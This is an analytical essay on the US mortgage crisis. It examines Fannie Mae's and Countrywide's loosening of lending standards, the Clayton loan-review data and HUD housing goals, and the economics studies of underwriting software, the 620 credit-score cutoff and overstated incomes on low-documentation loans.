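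In June 2005 Tom Lund, who ran Fannie Mae's business of guaranteeing home loans, gave a presentation describing "two stark choices" for the company. *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (Waxman, 2008), delivered at a congressional hearing, quoted from it. Fannie Mae could "stay the course" by concentrating on prime, fixed-rate loans and protecting the quality of its holdings. Or it could "meet the market where the market is" by buying subprime and other unusual mortgages, which would bring more revenue but also higher credit losses and "increased exposure to unknown risks".

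According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*, Lund thought Fannie Mae lacked the systems and experience for riskier loans, and he advised it to stay the course while it studied whether the change in the market would last. Meanwhile, he asked for money to quietly develop the ability to handle subprime loans. An internal presentation the next month acknowledged growing concern about housing bubbles but warned that the company could become a "niche player", the Washington Examiner reported.

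Fannie Mae's largest customer, Countrywide, wanted it to buy a wider range of loans. Mudd told the commission's staff that he did not remember Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, making a threat that a newspaper had reported. But he agreed that the company was under pressure, and said that customers with so many other buyers did not need to spell out a threat. However, he also said that some major lenders discouraged Fannie Mae from entering the subprime market, apparently because they feared it would take borrowers from them or push down prices. Customer pressure therefore explains the move into Alt-A loans, which often lacked documents, better than the later move into subprime.

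### What changed after 2005

Mudd described the shift as a gradual increase in loans the company already bought, with no single moment of decision. But Fannie Mae's *2006 Corporate Priorities & Objectives* (2006) set explicit targets of more than 25 percent of the market for new mortgage securities and more than 55 percent of the business the company split with Freddie Mac. It also called for more subprime business. However, it required the share targets to be consistent with the company's risk guidelines and planned a stronger risk department, so managers had not openly agreed to trade safety for market share.

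Friend (2006) circulated *Highlights from the Cambridge Senior Management Group Offsite*, which gave the conclusions of a senior managers' meeting that July. The managers concluded that the home-loan business would say "yes" to customers by buying more subprime and Alt-A loans. They also thought the company's prices for guaranteeing loans were too conservative, because staff had added safety margins several times over.

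Fannie Mae's purchases also changed. Of the $516 billion of loans it acquired in 2006, about $142 billion, or 28 percent, had low documentation, and $65 billion had combined loan-to-value ratios above 95 percent, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*. The real estate news service Inman (2007) reported that adjustable-rate loans that were initially interest-only rose from about 5 percent of the company's volume in 2004 to about 9 percent in 2005 and 2006.

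Purchases of loans to people with low credit scores are harder to count, partly because Fannie Mae classified loans as subprime based on which lender made them. Its Desktop Underwriter software approved some borrowers with weak credit, at a higher price, under a program called Expanded Approval. In a 2011 lawsuit against Mudd and two colleagues, the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the company had reported only $4.8 billion of subprime loans at the end of 2006 and had left out $43 billion of Expanded Approval loans.

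Fannie Mae's regulator reviewed four years of examinations in *Proposed Appointment of the Federal Housing Finance Agency as Conservator* (Dickerson, 2008). It found that the company relaxed some underwriting standards in 2005 and 2006, including its documentation requirements, and set no limit on its total Alt-A holdings. Fannie Mae did not tighten its Alt-A rules until the second half of 2007.

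Some of the loosening came from model drift and needed no change in the rules. Examiners found in 2007 that some of the models in Desktop Underwriter relied on data from the 1990s, when borrowers and market conditions were very different. The models that estimated how much the company would lose on a default used data from 2002 and earlier, so they did not reflect losses on newer kinds of loan.

The company also charged too little for the risks it could measure. Its pricing model calculated a fee for guaranteeing each type of loan, and sales staff then negotiated the actual fee with the lender. If the model put the fee for a $200,000 Alt-A loan at $800 a year and the lender got it for $600, Fannie Mae would be accepting the risk for three-quarters of its own estimate of a fair price. Dickerson reported that actual fees were below the modeled ones in 2006 and 2007 because the company wanted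 to gain market share and compete with Wall Street and Freddie Mac. Mudd said there was huge uncertainty about whether the modeled fees were right, since new products had little history. A careful seller would have charged more than the modeled fees to allow for that uncertainty.

Dickerson wrote his memo to justify the government's takeover of Fannie Mae the next day, when the loans' performance was already well known. His agency had been less alarmed in its examination for 2005, which noted that Alt-A loans were adding to credit risk but took some comfort from their insurance and limited volume. Mudd recalled no regulator telling him that his decisions were imprudent. The fees and the age of the data are stronger evidence than Dickerson's verdict on the managers, because they don't depend on hindsight.

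Management could argue that it was recalibrating. In its strategic plan for 2007 to 2011, Fannie Mae described itself as "still remarkably risk-averse". Over ten years it had earned $44.2 billion and lost $3.1 billion on bad credit, and banks' loss rate on home loans was about five times as high. But that record came mostly from safer loans and rising house prices. By the plan's figures, a quarter of the losses came in 2006, about three times the annual average for the previous nine years. The company needed evidence of how loans with unverified incomes would perform when prices fell, which its record could not provide.

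### Warnings from the risk staff

Some employees objected at the time. Waxman quoted a senior Fannie Mae official who wrote in November 2005 that the prices of many private mortgage securities did not reflect their combination of risks. In October 2006 the chief risk officer told Mudd that he saw "inadequate regard for the control process". In July 2007 he complained that the board had been assured the company had the will and money to take more credit risk, while he faced a 16 percent budget cut and controls that were far from adequate.

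In 2004, Freddie Mac's chief risk officer urged the chief executive to stop buying loans that required no proof of income or assets. Waxman said that the company fired the risk officer instead.

These emails prove that senior managers heard about the danger, in one case early. But the emails are not a fair sample of the advice those managers received, because Waxman's committee obtained nearly 400,000 documents from the two companies and quoted only a few. Any large lender's files contain some warnings, including warnings about loans that turned out well. A better test would compare how often risk staff objected, and how often managers overruled them, before and after 2005.

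### Countrywide matches its rivals

Countrywide was the largest U.S. mortgage lender for most of the boom. In 2004 its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, announced that it would seek to raise its share of new mortgages from 12 percent to 30 percent. Its president, David Sambol, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that its essential strategy was to make whatever loans it could sell to investors.

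In a 2009 fraud complaint against Mozilo, Sambol and a colleague, the Securities and Exchange Commission said Countrywide followed what the agency called a matching strategy, committing itself to offer any product or underwriting guideline available from at least one competitor, including subprime specialists. Matching produces looser limits than any one rival has. If one lender accepts credit scores as low as 580 but requires a 20 percent down payment, and another requires no down payment but a score of 680, a lender that matches both takes on the riskiest customers of each. Countrywide's chief risk officer, John McMurray, warned that outsiders might see this as handing over the company's risk standards to whoever had the most liberal guidelines.

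Countrywide's underwriting software referred loans that failed even these guidelines to a human underwriter, who could grant limited exceptions. Loans that needed a bigger exception went to a central desk, which could approve them at a higher price. This system is sensible if the price covers the extra risk and someone tracks the results. According to the complaint, risk managers told a company committee in 2007 that exceptions were performing 2.8 times worse than loans within the guidelines. The three men settled in 2010 without admitting or denying the allegations, so no jury weighed this evidence.

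Countrywide's option adjustable-rate mortgages let borrowers choose each month's payment, including one too small to cover the interest, with the shortfall added to the debt. Golden West, a California savings bank that had sold such loans since the 1980s, gave borrowers up to ten years before resetting the payment to an amount that would pay off the loan in full. Countrywide and its rival Washington Mutual cut this period to as little as five years. In July 2004 Countrywide also raised its maximum loan-to-value ratio from 80 to 90 percent and lowered its minimum credit score to as low as 620. It loosened these limits again in early 2005.

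In emails of September 2004 and August 2005, Mozilo warned that the loans could bring "financial and reputational catastrophe" and told managers to leave property speculators to other banks, even if that meant slower growth. Countrywide went on expanding its holdings anyway. Wells Fargo made many other risky loans but refused to offer option adjustable-rate mortgages. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, told the commission that it lost revenue and volume as a result, a cost that Countrywide avoided by competing. Looser terms may not explain all the losses, however. Golden West kept its loans and had very low losses for decades, yet losses on them also jumped after Wachovia bought the bank and house prices fell.

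New Century, the subprime lender whose loans were discussed earlier, weakened its internal checks. In June 2004 its quality assurance department reported severe errors in 25 percent of the loans it had audited from November and December 2003. The chief operating officer recommended leaving those results out of performance statistics, and in 2005 the company closed the department, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*. The president of its lending subsidiary cut the internal audit budget after the auditors rated loan production unsatisfactory in seven of nine reviews. The company's bankruptcy examiner blamed an obsession with making more loans. A firm may want to grow whether or not it has strong rivals, so this record shows the erosion of controls more clearly than it shows that competition caused it.

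### The High Speed Swim Lane

In 2007, as the subprime market collapsed, a Countrywide division that had specialized in subprime loans switched to prime loans, which it could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Its new process, called the High Speed Swim Lane, removed underwriters from the review of many loans and gave much of the work to less qualified processors. Edward O'Donnell, a former Countrywide executive, sued on the government's behalf, and the Justice Department took up the case. In 2013, a jury found Countrywide, its new owner Bank of America and one executive liable for fraud. Judge Jed Rakoff imposed a $1.27 billion penalty on the bank, using a government expert's estimate that about 43 percent of the loans had material defects.

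A federal appeals court reversed the verdict in May 2016. Countrywide had promised investment-quality loans in sales contracts it signed before the swim lane began. The court held that breaking such a promise is fraud only if the seller intended to break it when making it. The government had not proved that intent, and the judges wrote that it had shown at most a deliberate breach of contract.

The court assumed that employees knew many of the loans were poor and sold them anyway, so its ruling did not clear the loans. The ruling shows why a record of what people knew at one date may not establish what they intended at another. The case also fits the competition explanation less well than Countrywide's matching of competitors' looser limits does. The swim lane started when rivals were failing and the division needed new revenue, so the division had a reason to want faster approvals even without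 a competitor's looser limit to match.

Fannie Mae could also make lenders buy back defective loans, but Dickerson found that it had treated lenders differently and had let a massive backlog of these claims build up with Countrywide, sometimes for years. Fannie Mae's limit was therefore weakest for Countrywide, the customer it most needed to keep.

### Clayton's review of 911,000 loans

The emails cover a few companies, but data from Clayton Holdings, which investment banks hired to check loans before buying them, cover many. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*, Clayton reviewed 911,039 loans between January 2006 and June 2007. Of these, 54 percent met the guidelines, 18 percent fell short but had enough compensating strengths, and 28 percent failed. Clayton's clients waived the problems and accepted 39 percent of the failed loans, or about 11 percent of all the loans reviewed.

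Those percentages describe the loans Clayton reviewed, not the loans its clients bought. According to *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (2010), a client usually picked 10 to 20 percent of a pool for review. It could pick loans at random or pick ones that worried it, such as those with low credit scores, and it generally didn't tell Clayton which method it had used.

The table shows how much this matters for a hypothetical pool of 10,000 loans, of which Clayton reviews 1,000 and fails 280. The client rejects 171 of the failed loans and buys everything else in the pool. The second column assumes that the client picked the riskier loans for review and that 10 percent of the unreviewed loans would fail.

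| | Random sample | Sample of riskier loans |
|---|---|---|
| Failing loans the client waives in | 109 | 109 |
| Failing loans among the 9,000 nobody reviewed | 2,520 | 900 |
| Failing loans as a share of all loans bought | 27% | 10% |

In both cases, the unreviewed loans matter far more than the waivers. A client that rejected every failing loan in a random sample would still have bought a pool in which about 26 percent of the loans failed. Nobody can say where the real pools fell, inside this range or outside it, without knowing how each client chose its sample.

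Beal, a senior vice president at Clayton, also objected to reading the figures in isolation. Clayton compared each loan with the lender's guidelines and the client's own tolerances, so a grade alone didn't show whether the loan was good or likely to default. Loans that failed a strict lender's guidelines might be safer than loans that passed a lax lender's. Some failures were serious, such as an income that was implausible for the borrower's job, while others were small, such as a credit score of 640 where the guideline required 650.

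Given her objection, the 28 percent cannot be used as a measure of bad loans. The objection is a weaker defense of the waivers, which overrode Clayton's judgment that a loan lacked enough compensating strengths. Clients may have had a business reason for the waivers, because they used the findings to negotiate lower prices. But to Clayton's knowledge, its reports did not reach investors or rating agencies, so the client could keep the discount and pass on the risk. Exceptions were common among the loans reviewed, but the data do not show how many waivers came from fear of losing the pool to another bidder.

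### Housing goals as a rival explanation

Fannie Mae also answered to Congress. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set goals for the share of Fannie Mae's purchases that had to serve particular groups. The main goal, for households with low and moderate incomes, rose from 50 percent in 2004 to 52 percent in 2005 and 56 percent in 2008. Mudd said that ordinary business roughly met a goal of 50 percent, but higher goals forced the company to seek out qualifying loans. Pressure from competitors and pressure from the housing goals therefore both increased in 2005, and the timing alone can't separate their effects.

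Peter Wallison, a member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, argued in his dissent from its report that government housing policy was the main cause of the crisis. He quoted HUD's hope that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would "reach deeper into the subprime market". He also relied on research by Edward Pinto, a former chief credit officer of Fannie Mae, who estimated that about half of all American mortgages, some 27 million, were subprime or otherwise risky by 2008. Wallison complained to the House Financial Services Committee in 2011 that the commission had paid no serious attention to Pinto's work. *The Role of Government Affordable Housing Policy* (2009), by Republican staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, similarly traced the housing bubble to federal intervention.

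The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the HUD goals contributed only marginally to the two companies' risky purchases. It also disputed Pinto's grouping of the companies' loans with those in private securities. It found that among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2 percent of the companies' loans were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of loans in private securities. The lenders and banks behind the private securities had no HUD goals to meet, but Wallison argued that the goals weakened lending standards across the market, partly because the two companies and subprime lenders competed for the same borrowers. If he was right, competition spread the goals' effect to firms that were not subject to them.

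The goals are an especially poor explanation for purchases of Alt-A loans, which, according to Waxman, caused most of the two companies' credit losses in 2008. Many of these loans lacked the proof of income needed to count toward a goal, and each one that did not count made the goal harder to reach. Suppose Fannie Mae has bought 1,000 loans, 520 of which qualify, and exactly meets a 52 percent goal. If it then buys 100 Alt-A loans that don't qualify, it needs another 109 qualifying loans to get back to 52 percent. A company that cared only about the goals would have avoided most Alt-A loans. Competition for Alt-A business could also have led the company to buy additional risky loans that did qualify, to make up the percentage.

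Fannie Mae's own papers also indicate that its managers had not designed the new plans mainly to meet the HUD goals. The company's priorities for 2006 listed market share and subprime growth under business, and the HUD goals under its public mission. The summary that Friend circulated after the managers' meeting listed the plans' effect on the goals as a question still to assess.

The evidence that housing goals drove Fannie Mae's purchases is stronger for subprime loans than for Alt-A loans. Mudd said the company bought subprime securities partly because many of the loans behind them counted toward the goals, and that he had told HUD the goals would push it toward weaker borrowers than it was comfortable with. Dickerson, who had no reason to protect Mudd, also named market share, revenue and housing goals together as the motives. When the commission's staff asked Mudd how much each had mattered,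 he said he couldn't separate them. He and other former executives had an interest in blaming outside pressure, whether from competitors or from the goals, so the internal documents from 2005 and 2006 deserve more weight than their testimony. Those documents contain stronger evidence for competition than for the goals as the motive for the Alt-A purchases, but they can't be used to calculate how many of those loans Fannie Mae would have refused if its market share had been secure.

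## Studies of new software and credit-score cut-offs

Internal documents record managers' reasons for loosening a limit, but they can't show what would have happened if the limit had stayed where it was. Economists try to estimate this using natural experiments, in which similar lenders or borrowers are treated differently for reasons unrelated to their riskiness. Two useful ones in the mortgage record are the arrival of underwriting software in the mid-1990s and lenders' use of a credit score of 620 as a cut-off.

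### Two systems with different rules

The software study uses a design economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose 22 percent of the loans at some lenders are large relative to the borrower's income, and the share rises to 26 percent after the lenders install software with new rules. Part of the rise may come from lower interest rates or a stronger economy. If the share rises from 22 to 24 percent over the same years at similar lenders without the new rules, the estimated effect of the rules is the difference between the two changes, or 2 percentage points. The estimate is sound only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new rules.

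Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae accidentally created two such groups by testing their underwriting systems with selected lenders before the 1995 release. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector used statistical rules from the start, while Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter adopted similar ones only around 1997. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared nine early users of Loan Prospector with seventeen early users of Desktop Underwriter. All of them had chosen to automate early, so willingness to adopt new technology can't explain the differences between them. A lender usually picked the system of the company that already bought its loans, because neither company accepted decisions made by the other's software and running both systems was expensive. Fleet Mortgage, for example, started with Desktop Underwriter because it typically sold about 60 percent of its business to Fannie Mae.

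The comparison covers about 675,000 home-purchase loans made from 1992 to 1996. It matches loans by ZIP code, year, the borrower's income group and the type of buyer the loan was sold to. The records don't include debt-to-income ratios, so Johnson and Tzur-Ilan instead counted loans of more than 2.5 times the borrower's annual income. In the mid-1990s, a household that borrowed one year's income spent about 11 percent of its income on the mortgage, property tax and insurance. At 2.5 times income, these costs came to 27.5 percent, and payments of 8.5 percent on other debts would bring the total to 36 percent, the usual limit in manual underwriting.

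Loan Prospector raised the share of these large loans by 1.94 percentage points, from an average of 22 percent. The effect was close to zero for government-insured loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae, which still had to meet other limits. This is good evidence that the new rules caused the increase, because if lenders using Loan Prospector had been trying to grow in general, those loans would probably have been affected too.

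House prices also rose faster where Loan Prospector's early users did more business. For every additional 4.4 percentage points of local market share these lenders held in 1993, prices were about 1.8 percent higher by 1996. Before the software arrived, prices in these areas had followed the same path as elsewhere. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found no clear price effect from Desktop Underwriter in its early years, so automation alone probably did not cause the increase.

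The price effect is surprisingly large for such a small change in lending. If lenders with an additional 4.4 percent of a market make two more large loans per hundred, the area gets about one more large loan per thousand. Yet the paper's estimates for whole areas imply that the share of large loans rose by about one per hundred. Rising prices make buyers borrow more, which could explain part of the gap, and other local lenders may have loosened their limits to keep customers. The study gives better evidence that the new rules raised prices than of how, or by how much, they did so.

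### Was the old debt limit worth keeping?

Foote and colleagues argue that the old debt limit did little to prevent defaults, in which case loosening it was recalibration. Most defaults involve a loss of income, and a borrower who spends 30 percent of her income on debts and one who spends 45 percent are both unable to pay after losing a job. A low initial ratio of debt payments to income helps only when the loss of income is small enough for the borrower to absorb. Federal Reserve researchers who reviewed the evidence in 1996 concluded that the initial ratio was "at best, only weakly related" to default once they took other factors into account.

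One borrower who benefited from automated underwriting was Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 house. She got approval in three days, even though the mortgage payments would take nearly 45 percent of her income, a share many lenders would have refused.

But the evidence for loosening the limit had a weakness. Under the manual rules, a borrower with a high ratio generally got a loan only if an underwriter saw another strength, such as an unusually secure job. If the data did not record that strength, high ratios would look safer than they were. This is a reason to loosen a limit in steps and watch the results, as Freddie Mac did with its early scorecard. By 1999 both companies seem to have accepted high ratios for a much wider range of borrowers.

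Foote and colleagues also used the relationship between income and borrowing to ask what caused the boom of the 2000s. They estimated, for each year,

log(loan) = α + β × log(income),

where β is roughly the percentage by which the average loan rises when income rises by 1 percent. Looser income limits should help mostly the people whom the old limits held back. If those people have low incomes, their loans grow faster than other people's and β falls. In federal loan records and a national housing survey, β fell during the 1990s and then leveled off. In the 2000s, average loans grew at about the same rate across the income distribution. Foote and colleagues conclude that a new loosening of income limits did not start the boom. In their account, people at all income levels expected house prices to keep rising, and lenders loosened their limits in response to the same optimism.

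### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers accept that statistical software loosened debt limits in the 1990s for reasons largely unrelated to the state of the housing market. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan did not measure defaults, so they do not challenge the claim that debt-to-income ratios predicted defaults poorly. The papers disagree about whether the looser limits had much effect on house prices.

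The papers differ first on who borrowed more. Foote and colleagues find that the 1990s expansion favored people with low current incomes, especially young college graduates who could expect to earn more later. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find no larger effect on low-income borrowers than on others. If looser rules can raise borrowing at every income level, the similar growth of loans across income levels in the 2000s is much weaker evidence that expectations caused the boom.

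The two papers also differ on how quickly lenders adopted the software. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, the earlier paper dismissed a price effect partly because it assumed immediate adoption. Fewer than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system in the first half of 1997, and usage leveled off at just over 60 percent in 2001. That slow spread fits the path of national house prices better than immediate adoption does.

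Johnson and Tzur-Ilan extend their local estimate to the whole country and calculate that the software could account for a 16 percent rise in house prices between 1993 and 2005. They warn that this assumes later users responded like the first ones and that the national market responded like a single ZIP code. A ZIP code can draw on money from elsewhere, but extra borrowing across the whole country may push up interest rates and slow the rise in prices. The figure is therefore at most a rough sign that the software helped start the boom. Their loan comparison stops in 1996, so it can't explain why lenders made the much riskier loans of 2005 and 2006.

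The price effect also complicates the case for recalibration, because a limit that is reasonable for each loan can still add to risk when most lenders adopt it. If the new limit raises house prices, borrowers in trouble can sell for more than they owe, so defaults stay low and the limit looks safe in the data. Shared software can also spread a mistake. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that prices moved more closely together in counties whose lenders used the same system, although the typical effect was small.

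### A jump at 620

In July 1995, Freddie Mac's head of risk management, Michael Stamper, wrote to the lenders that sold loans to the company. According to Foote and colleagues, Stamper told them to give a basic review to borrowers with credit scores above 660, a more comprehensive one to those between 620 and 660, and a "particularly detailed" one to those below 620. Fannie Mae recommended the same cut-offs within months. The 620 cut-off therefore began as a guide to how closely to review an application, and a lower score did not rule out a loan.

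A sharp cut-off allows a comparison called a regression discontinuity. Borrowers who score 619 and 620 are almost identical, so if their loans perform very differently, something other than the borrowers' credit records must have changed at the line. The researcher fits one curve to the default rates below 620 and another to those at 620 and above:

default rate = α + βT + f(score) + T × g(score).

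T is 1 for scores of 620 or more and 0 otherwise. Scores are measured as distance from 620, where the curves f and g are both zero, so β is the size of the jump at 620. If the curve for scores below 620 reaches 7 percent at the cut-off and the curve for scores above it starts at 9.3 percent, the jump is 2.3 percentage points.

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007; final version 2010) applied this design to more than a million subprime home-purchase loans that lenders had sold into private securities between 2001 and 2006. On average, about twice as many low-documentation loans had scores just above 620 as just below it. Default rates ought to fall slightly as scores rise, but at 620 they went up. The increase was 2.3 percentage points for loans made in 2005, compared with an average default rate of 7.8 percent, and 4.4 points for loans made in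 2006, compared with an average of 15.5 percent. Interest rates and loan-to-value ratios in this sample were similar on both sides of 620.

Lenders can produce both jumps by checking applicants more carefully on one side of the cut-off than on the other. In the following hypothetical example, the same kinds of people apply on each side of 620, and the lender investigates thoroughly only those who score below it.

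| | Score of 619 | Score of 620 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would default | 10 | 10 |
| Loans approved | 40 | 80 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 3 | 8 |
| Default rate on approved loans | 7.5% | 10% |

Keys and colleagues attribute the lighter checks to securitization. Investors priced loans on facts that a lender could put in a data file, such as the credit score, and not on what a loan officer might learn with more effort, such as whether the borrower's income was likely to last. A lender that expected to sell the loan therefore had little reason to find out. If investors treated 620 as a minimum, loans just above it were easier to sell, so lenders had less reason to check them.

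Two further comparisons support this reading. Loans with full documentation had a similar cut-off at 600, with about twice as many loans just above it as just below, but no significant jump in defaults. This would make sense if the extra documents left less for a loan officer to discover. Georgia in 2002 and New Jersey in 2003 passed laws against predatory lending that made local loans harder to securitize. The differences around 620 shrank while the states strictly enforced these laws and returned after the states relaxed them.

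### Who was following the rule?

The jump at 620 could also have a simpler cause. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, argue that lenders checked less above 620 because Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae had told them to examine applicants below it more closely. The two companies wrote the cut-offs into their contracts with lenders, and widely used underwriting software spread them. A cut-off also makes sense for a lender that pays a fixed cost for each detailed review. In this account, lenders would have changed their behavior at 620 even if loans above and below that score had been equally easy to sell.

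To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can check whether the share of loans that lenders sold also jumps at 620. The original study's main data covered only securitized loans, so they could not show how many loans lenders had kept. Bubb and Kaufman used records of both sold and kept loans. The table gives their results for four groups, with changes in defaults and sales in percentage points.

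| Loans | Additional loans just above 620 | Default rate just below 620 | Jump in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, 2003–2007 | 52% | 16.8% | 3.2 | All loans in this group were sold |
| Too large for either company to buy, 2003–2007 | About 100% | 31.2% | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| All loans, 2008–2009 | 45% | 13.4% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Government-insured loans, 2008–2009 | 40% | 13.4% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

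The loans from 2008 and 2009 are the most informative because private securitization had almost disappeared by then. The changes in the share sold at 620 are tiny and not statistically significant, yet lenders still made many more loans just above 620 than just below it. The jumps in defaults are smaller than before, partly because Bubb and Kaufman could follow these loans for only 18 months instead of 36, and the jump for all loans is only marginally significant. The jump in the number of loans had grown fairly steadily since the late 1990s and was largest in 2009 and 2010. If private buyers had been its only cause, it should have collapsed along with their market.

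Bubb and Kaufman also show why the number of securitized loans is a poor measure of how easy loans are to sell. Lenders kept about 41 percent more loans just above 620 than just below it, and the default rate on those loans jumped by 6.5 points. A rise in approvals above the line, with lenders selling some of the loans and keeping others, explains this more simply than the original study's logic does. Applied only to the loans lenders kept, that logic could lead someone to conclude that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

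They also object to the test based on state laws. Georgia's law required lenders to certify, before making certain loans, that the borrower had received counseling, and to have reason to believe the borrower could pay. Such rules could reduce defaults directly, whatever their effect on securitization.

### The reply

In a 2010 response, the original authors argued that their critics had mixed two separate markets. According to Bubb and Kaufman, the response assigned each loan to either the market served by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or the one served by private securitizers. Only low-documentation loans in the private market then showed jumps at 620, where the share sold rose 5.4 percentage points from about 72 percent and the default rate rose 7.1 points from about 35 percent. The published version, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), maintains that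 securitization affected how lenders screened low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share they sold and the time each sale took.

The two markets partly overlapped. Bubb and Kaufman found that 18 percent of the loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy had been held by one of those companies at one time and by a private securitizer at another. They also doubt that such small changes in the share of loans sold could have such large effects on defaults. At one lender in the response, the share sold rose by only 1.7 percentage points, from above 90 percent, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12 percent.

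This second objection is weaker than it looks, because a lender's incentive depends on the share of loans it keeps. When the share sold rises from 72 to 77.4 percent, the share kept falls from 28 to 22.6 percent, which cuts the lender's expected loss on a bad loan by about a fifth. Suppose a detailed review costs $200 and prevents an average loss of $800 to whoever owns the loan. A lender that keeps 28 percent of its loans saves $224 on average and does the review, while one that keeps 22.6 percent saves about $181 and skips it. A small change in sales can therefore change the decision, but only for lenders that were already nearly indifferent.

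The government-insured loans are harder to explain this way. Lenders sold more than 99 percent of them on both sides of 620, yet the jumps remain. Lenders were evidently using 620 as a screening rule for reasons other than easier sales. Easier sales may have added to the effect for low-documentation subprime loans, but the 620 comparison can't measure by how much. It also can't rule out that securitization made lenders less careful at every score, because it detects only changes at 620.

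### Effort on either side of a threshold

Both sides in this dispute take the jump in defaults as a sign that lenders checked applicants less carefully above 620. Stamper's letter had asked for extra care with weak borrowers, but in practice lenders also treated a passing score as a reason to take less care with borrowers who were barely stronger. Applicants just above and just below the line posed nearly the same risk. Once approved, those just above it defaulted more often, so an investor who used 620 as a mark of safety would have misjudged the loans closest to it.

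Borrowers probably adapted too. Bubb and Kaufman found that among loans from 2003 to 2007, low-documentation loans defaulted less often than fully documented ones just below a credit score of 620 (22 percent compared with 25 percent), but more often just above it (30 percent compared with 26 percent). Riskier applicants seem to have avoided documenting their finances where lenders let them. In 2008 and 2009, unusually many loans went to borrowers with scores of exactly 620, perhaps because some people waited to apply until their scores reached it.

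Whether lenders checked too little above the line depends on the cost of a default, the cost of a review, and the value of a loan to someone who would have repaid it, so the higher default rate alone is not enough to settle it. In the hypothetical example, the lender turns away 53 people with scores of 619 who would have repaid, but only 18 with scores of 620. Still, a lender that measured only the average default rate of everyone above 620 would have missed the higher rate near the line, because the weakest checks applied to a small group there.

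### Why competition drops out of both comparisons

Neither design measures the effect of competition, because each compares lenders or borrowers in the same market. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compare lenders in the same ZIP code and year, so both groups faced roughly the same rivals. If a Desktop Underwriter lender loosened its limits to keep up with a neighbor that used Loan Prospector, the gap between them would shrink and the study would understate the software's effect. The comparison around a credit score of 620 also can't measure competition, because the number of competing lenders does not suddenly change at that score.

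Fannie Mae may have adopted similar statistical rules around 1997 partly to match its rival's looser limit. But it also had access to much the same evidence about defaults, and Foote and colleagues report that its officials came to see statistical models as essential. Good evidence and a competitor's example were both reasons to loosen the rules, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. To isolate the effect of competition, a study would need lenders with the same software, the same kinds of borrowers and the same buyers for their loans, but different numbers of rivals.

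## Loan files and the failure of low-documentation lending

A lender can leave its debt limit where it is and still take on much more risk if it stops checking the income on the form. Suppose a lender caps the debt-to-income ratio at 40 percent. An applicant earns $5,000 a month and would owe $2,400, so her true ratio is 48 percent and the lender should refuse her. If she states an income of $6,000, a fifth more than she earns, her ratio on paper is exactly 40 percent and she passes. In general,

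true ratio = stated ratio × (1 + overstatement),

so an overstatement of 20 percent turns a limit of 40 percent into one of 48, and an overstatement of 50 percent turns it into one of 60.

### From the self-employed to the mass market

Low-documentation loans began as a sensible exception. Lenders used to offer them mainly to people with high incomes who were self-employed or whose earnings varied a lot, according to *The Prevalence and Impact of Misstated Incomes on Mortgage Loan Applications* (Blackburn and Vermilyea, 2010). A shop owner, for example, had no employer to certify her wages, but the lender had other grounds for believing she could pay. The table uses shares that Blackburn and Vermilyea collected for the two groups of loans in which missing documents were most common.

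| | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-A loans as a share of all mortgage lending | 3% | 16% |
| Share of Alt-A loans without full documentation | 65% | 84% |
| Subprime loans as a share of all mortgage lending | 9% | 24% |
| Share of subprime loans without full documentation | 28% | 42% |
| Implied share of all lending: Alt-A and subprime loans without full documentation | about 4.5% | about 23.5% |

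The last row is a rough calculation from the other four, and it leaves out prime loans with missing paperwork. Most of the growth in Alt-A and subprime lending came in 2004 and 2005.

*Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) gives the best view of this growth from inside a lender. It uses the records of all 721,767 loans that one large bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. The unnamed bank was among the ten largest American mortgage lenders in 2006. It made about 20,000 loans in the first half of 2004 and more than 154,000 in the second half of 2006. Low-documentation loans that came through independent brokers rose from 39 percent of its lending in 2004 to 59 percent by late 2006. At least 168,000 of the bank's low-documentation loans, about a third, went to people who were not self-employed.

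Blackburn and Vermilyea suggest that many lenders stopped checking income instead of raising their debt limits because they wanted looser standards than they were willing to announce. Loans that met the usual limits on paper looked better to investors, even if the figures were unsupported. This explanation of lenders' motives is conjecture, but it fits a market in which buyers priced loans from a data file.

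### Estimating what borrowers really earned

Jiang and colleagues could not observe low-documentation borrowers' true incomes, so they estimated them from borrowers whose income the bank had verified. Using 138,515 fully documented loans, they calculated how income varied with credit score, age, sex, race, year and local economic conditions. They used the resulting formula to estimate low-documentation borrowers' incomes, then compared the estimates with the incomes stated. They excluded the self-employed, who may have honest reasons to avoid the paperwork. On average, borrowers stated an income 28.7 percent above the estimate, a difference of $1,830 a month. The median overstatement was 20.0 percent, the figure in the example above.

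The method assumes that low-documentation borrowers actually earned no more, on average, than similar people who proved their income. This is plausible because people with high incomes can usually get better terms by proving them. But the formula explains only 6.9 percent of the variation in verified incomes, so it is nearly useless for judging any one borrower. The estimated average would also be wrong if the two groups differed in some way that the bank did not record.

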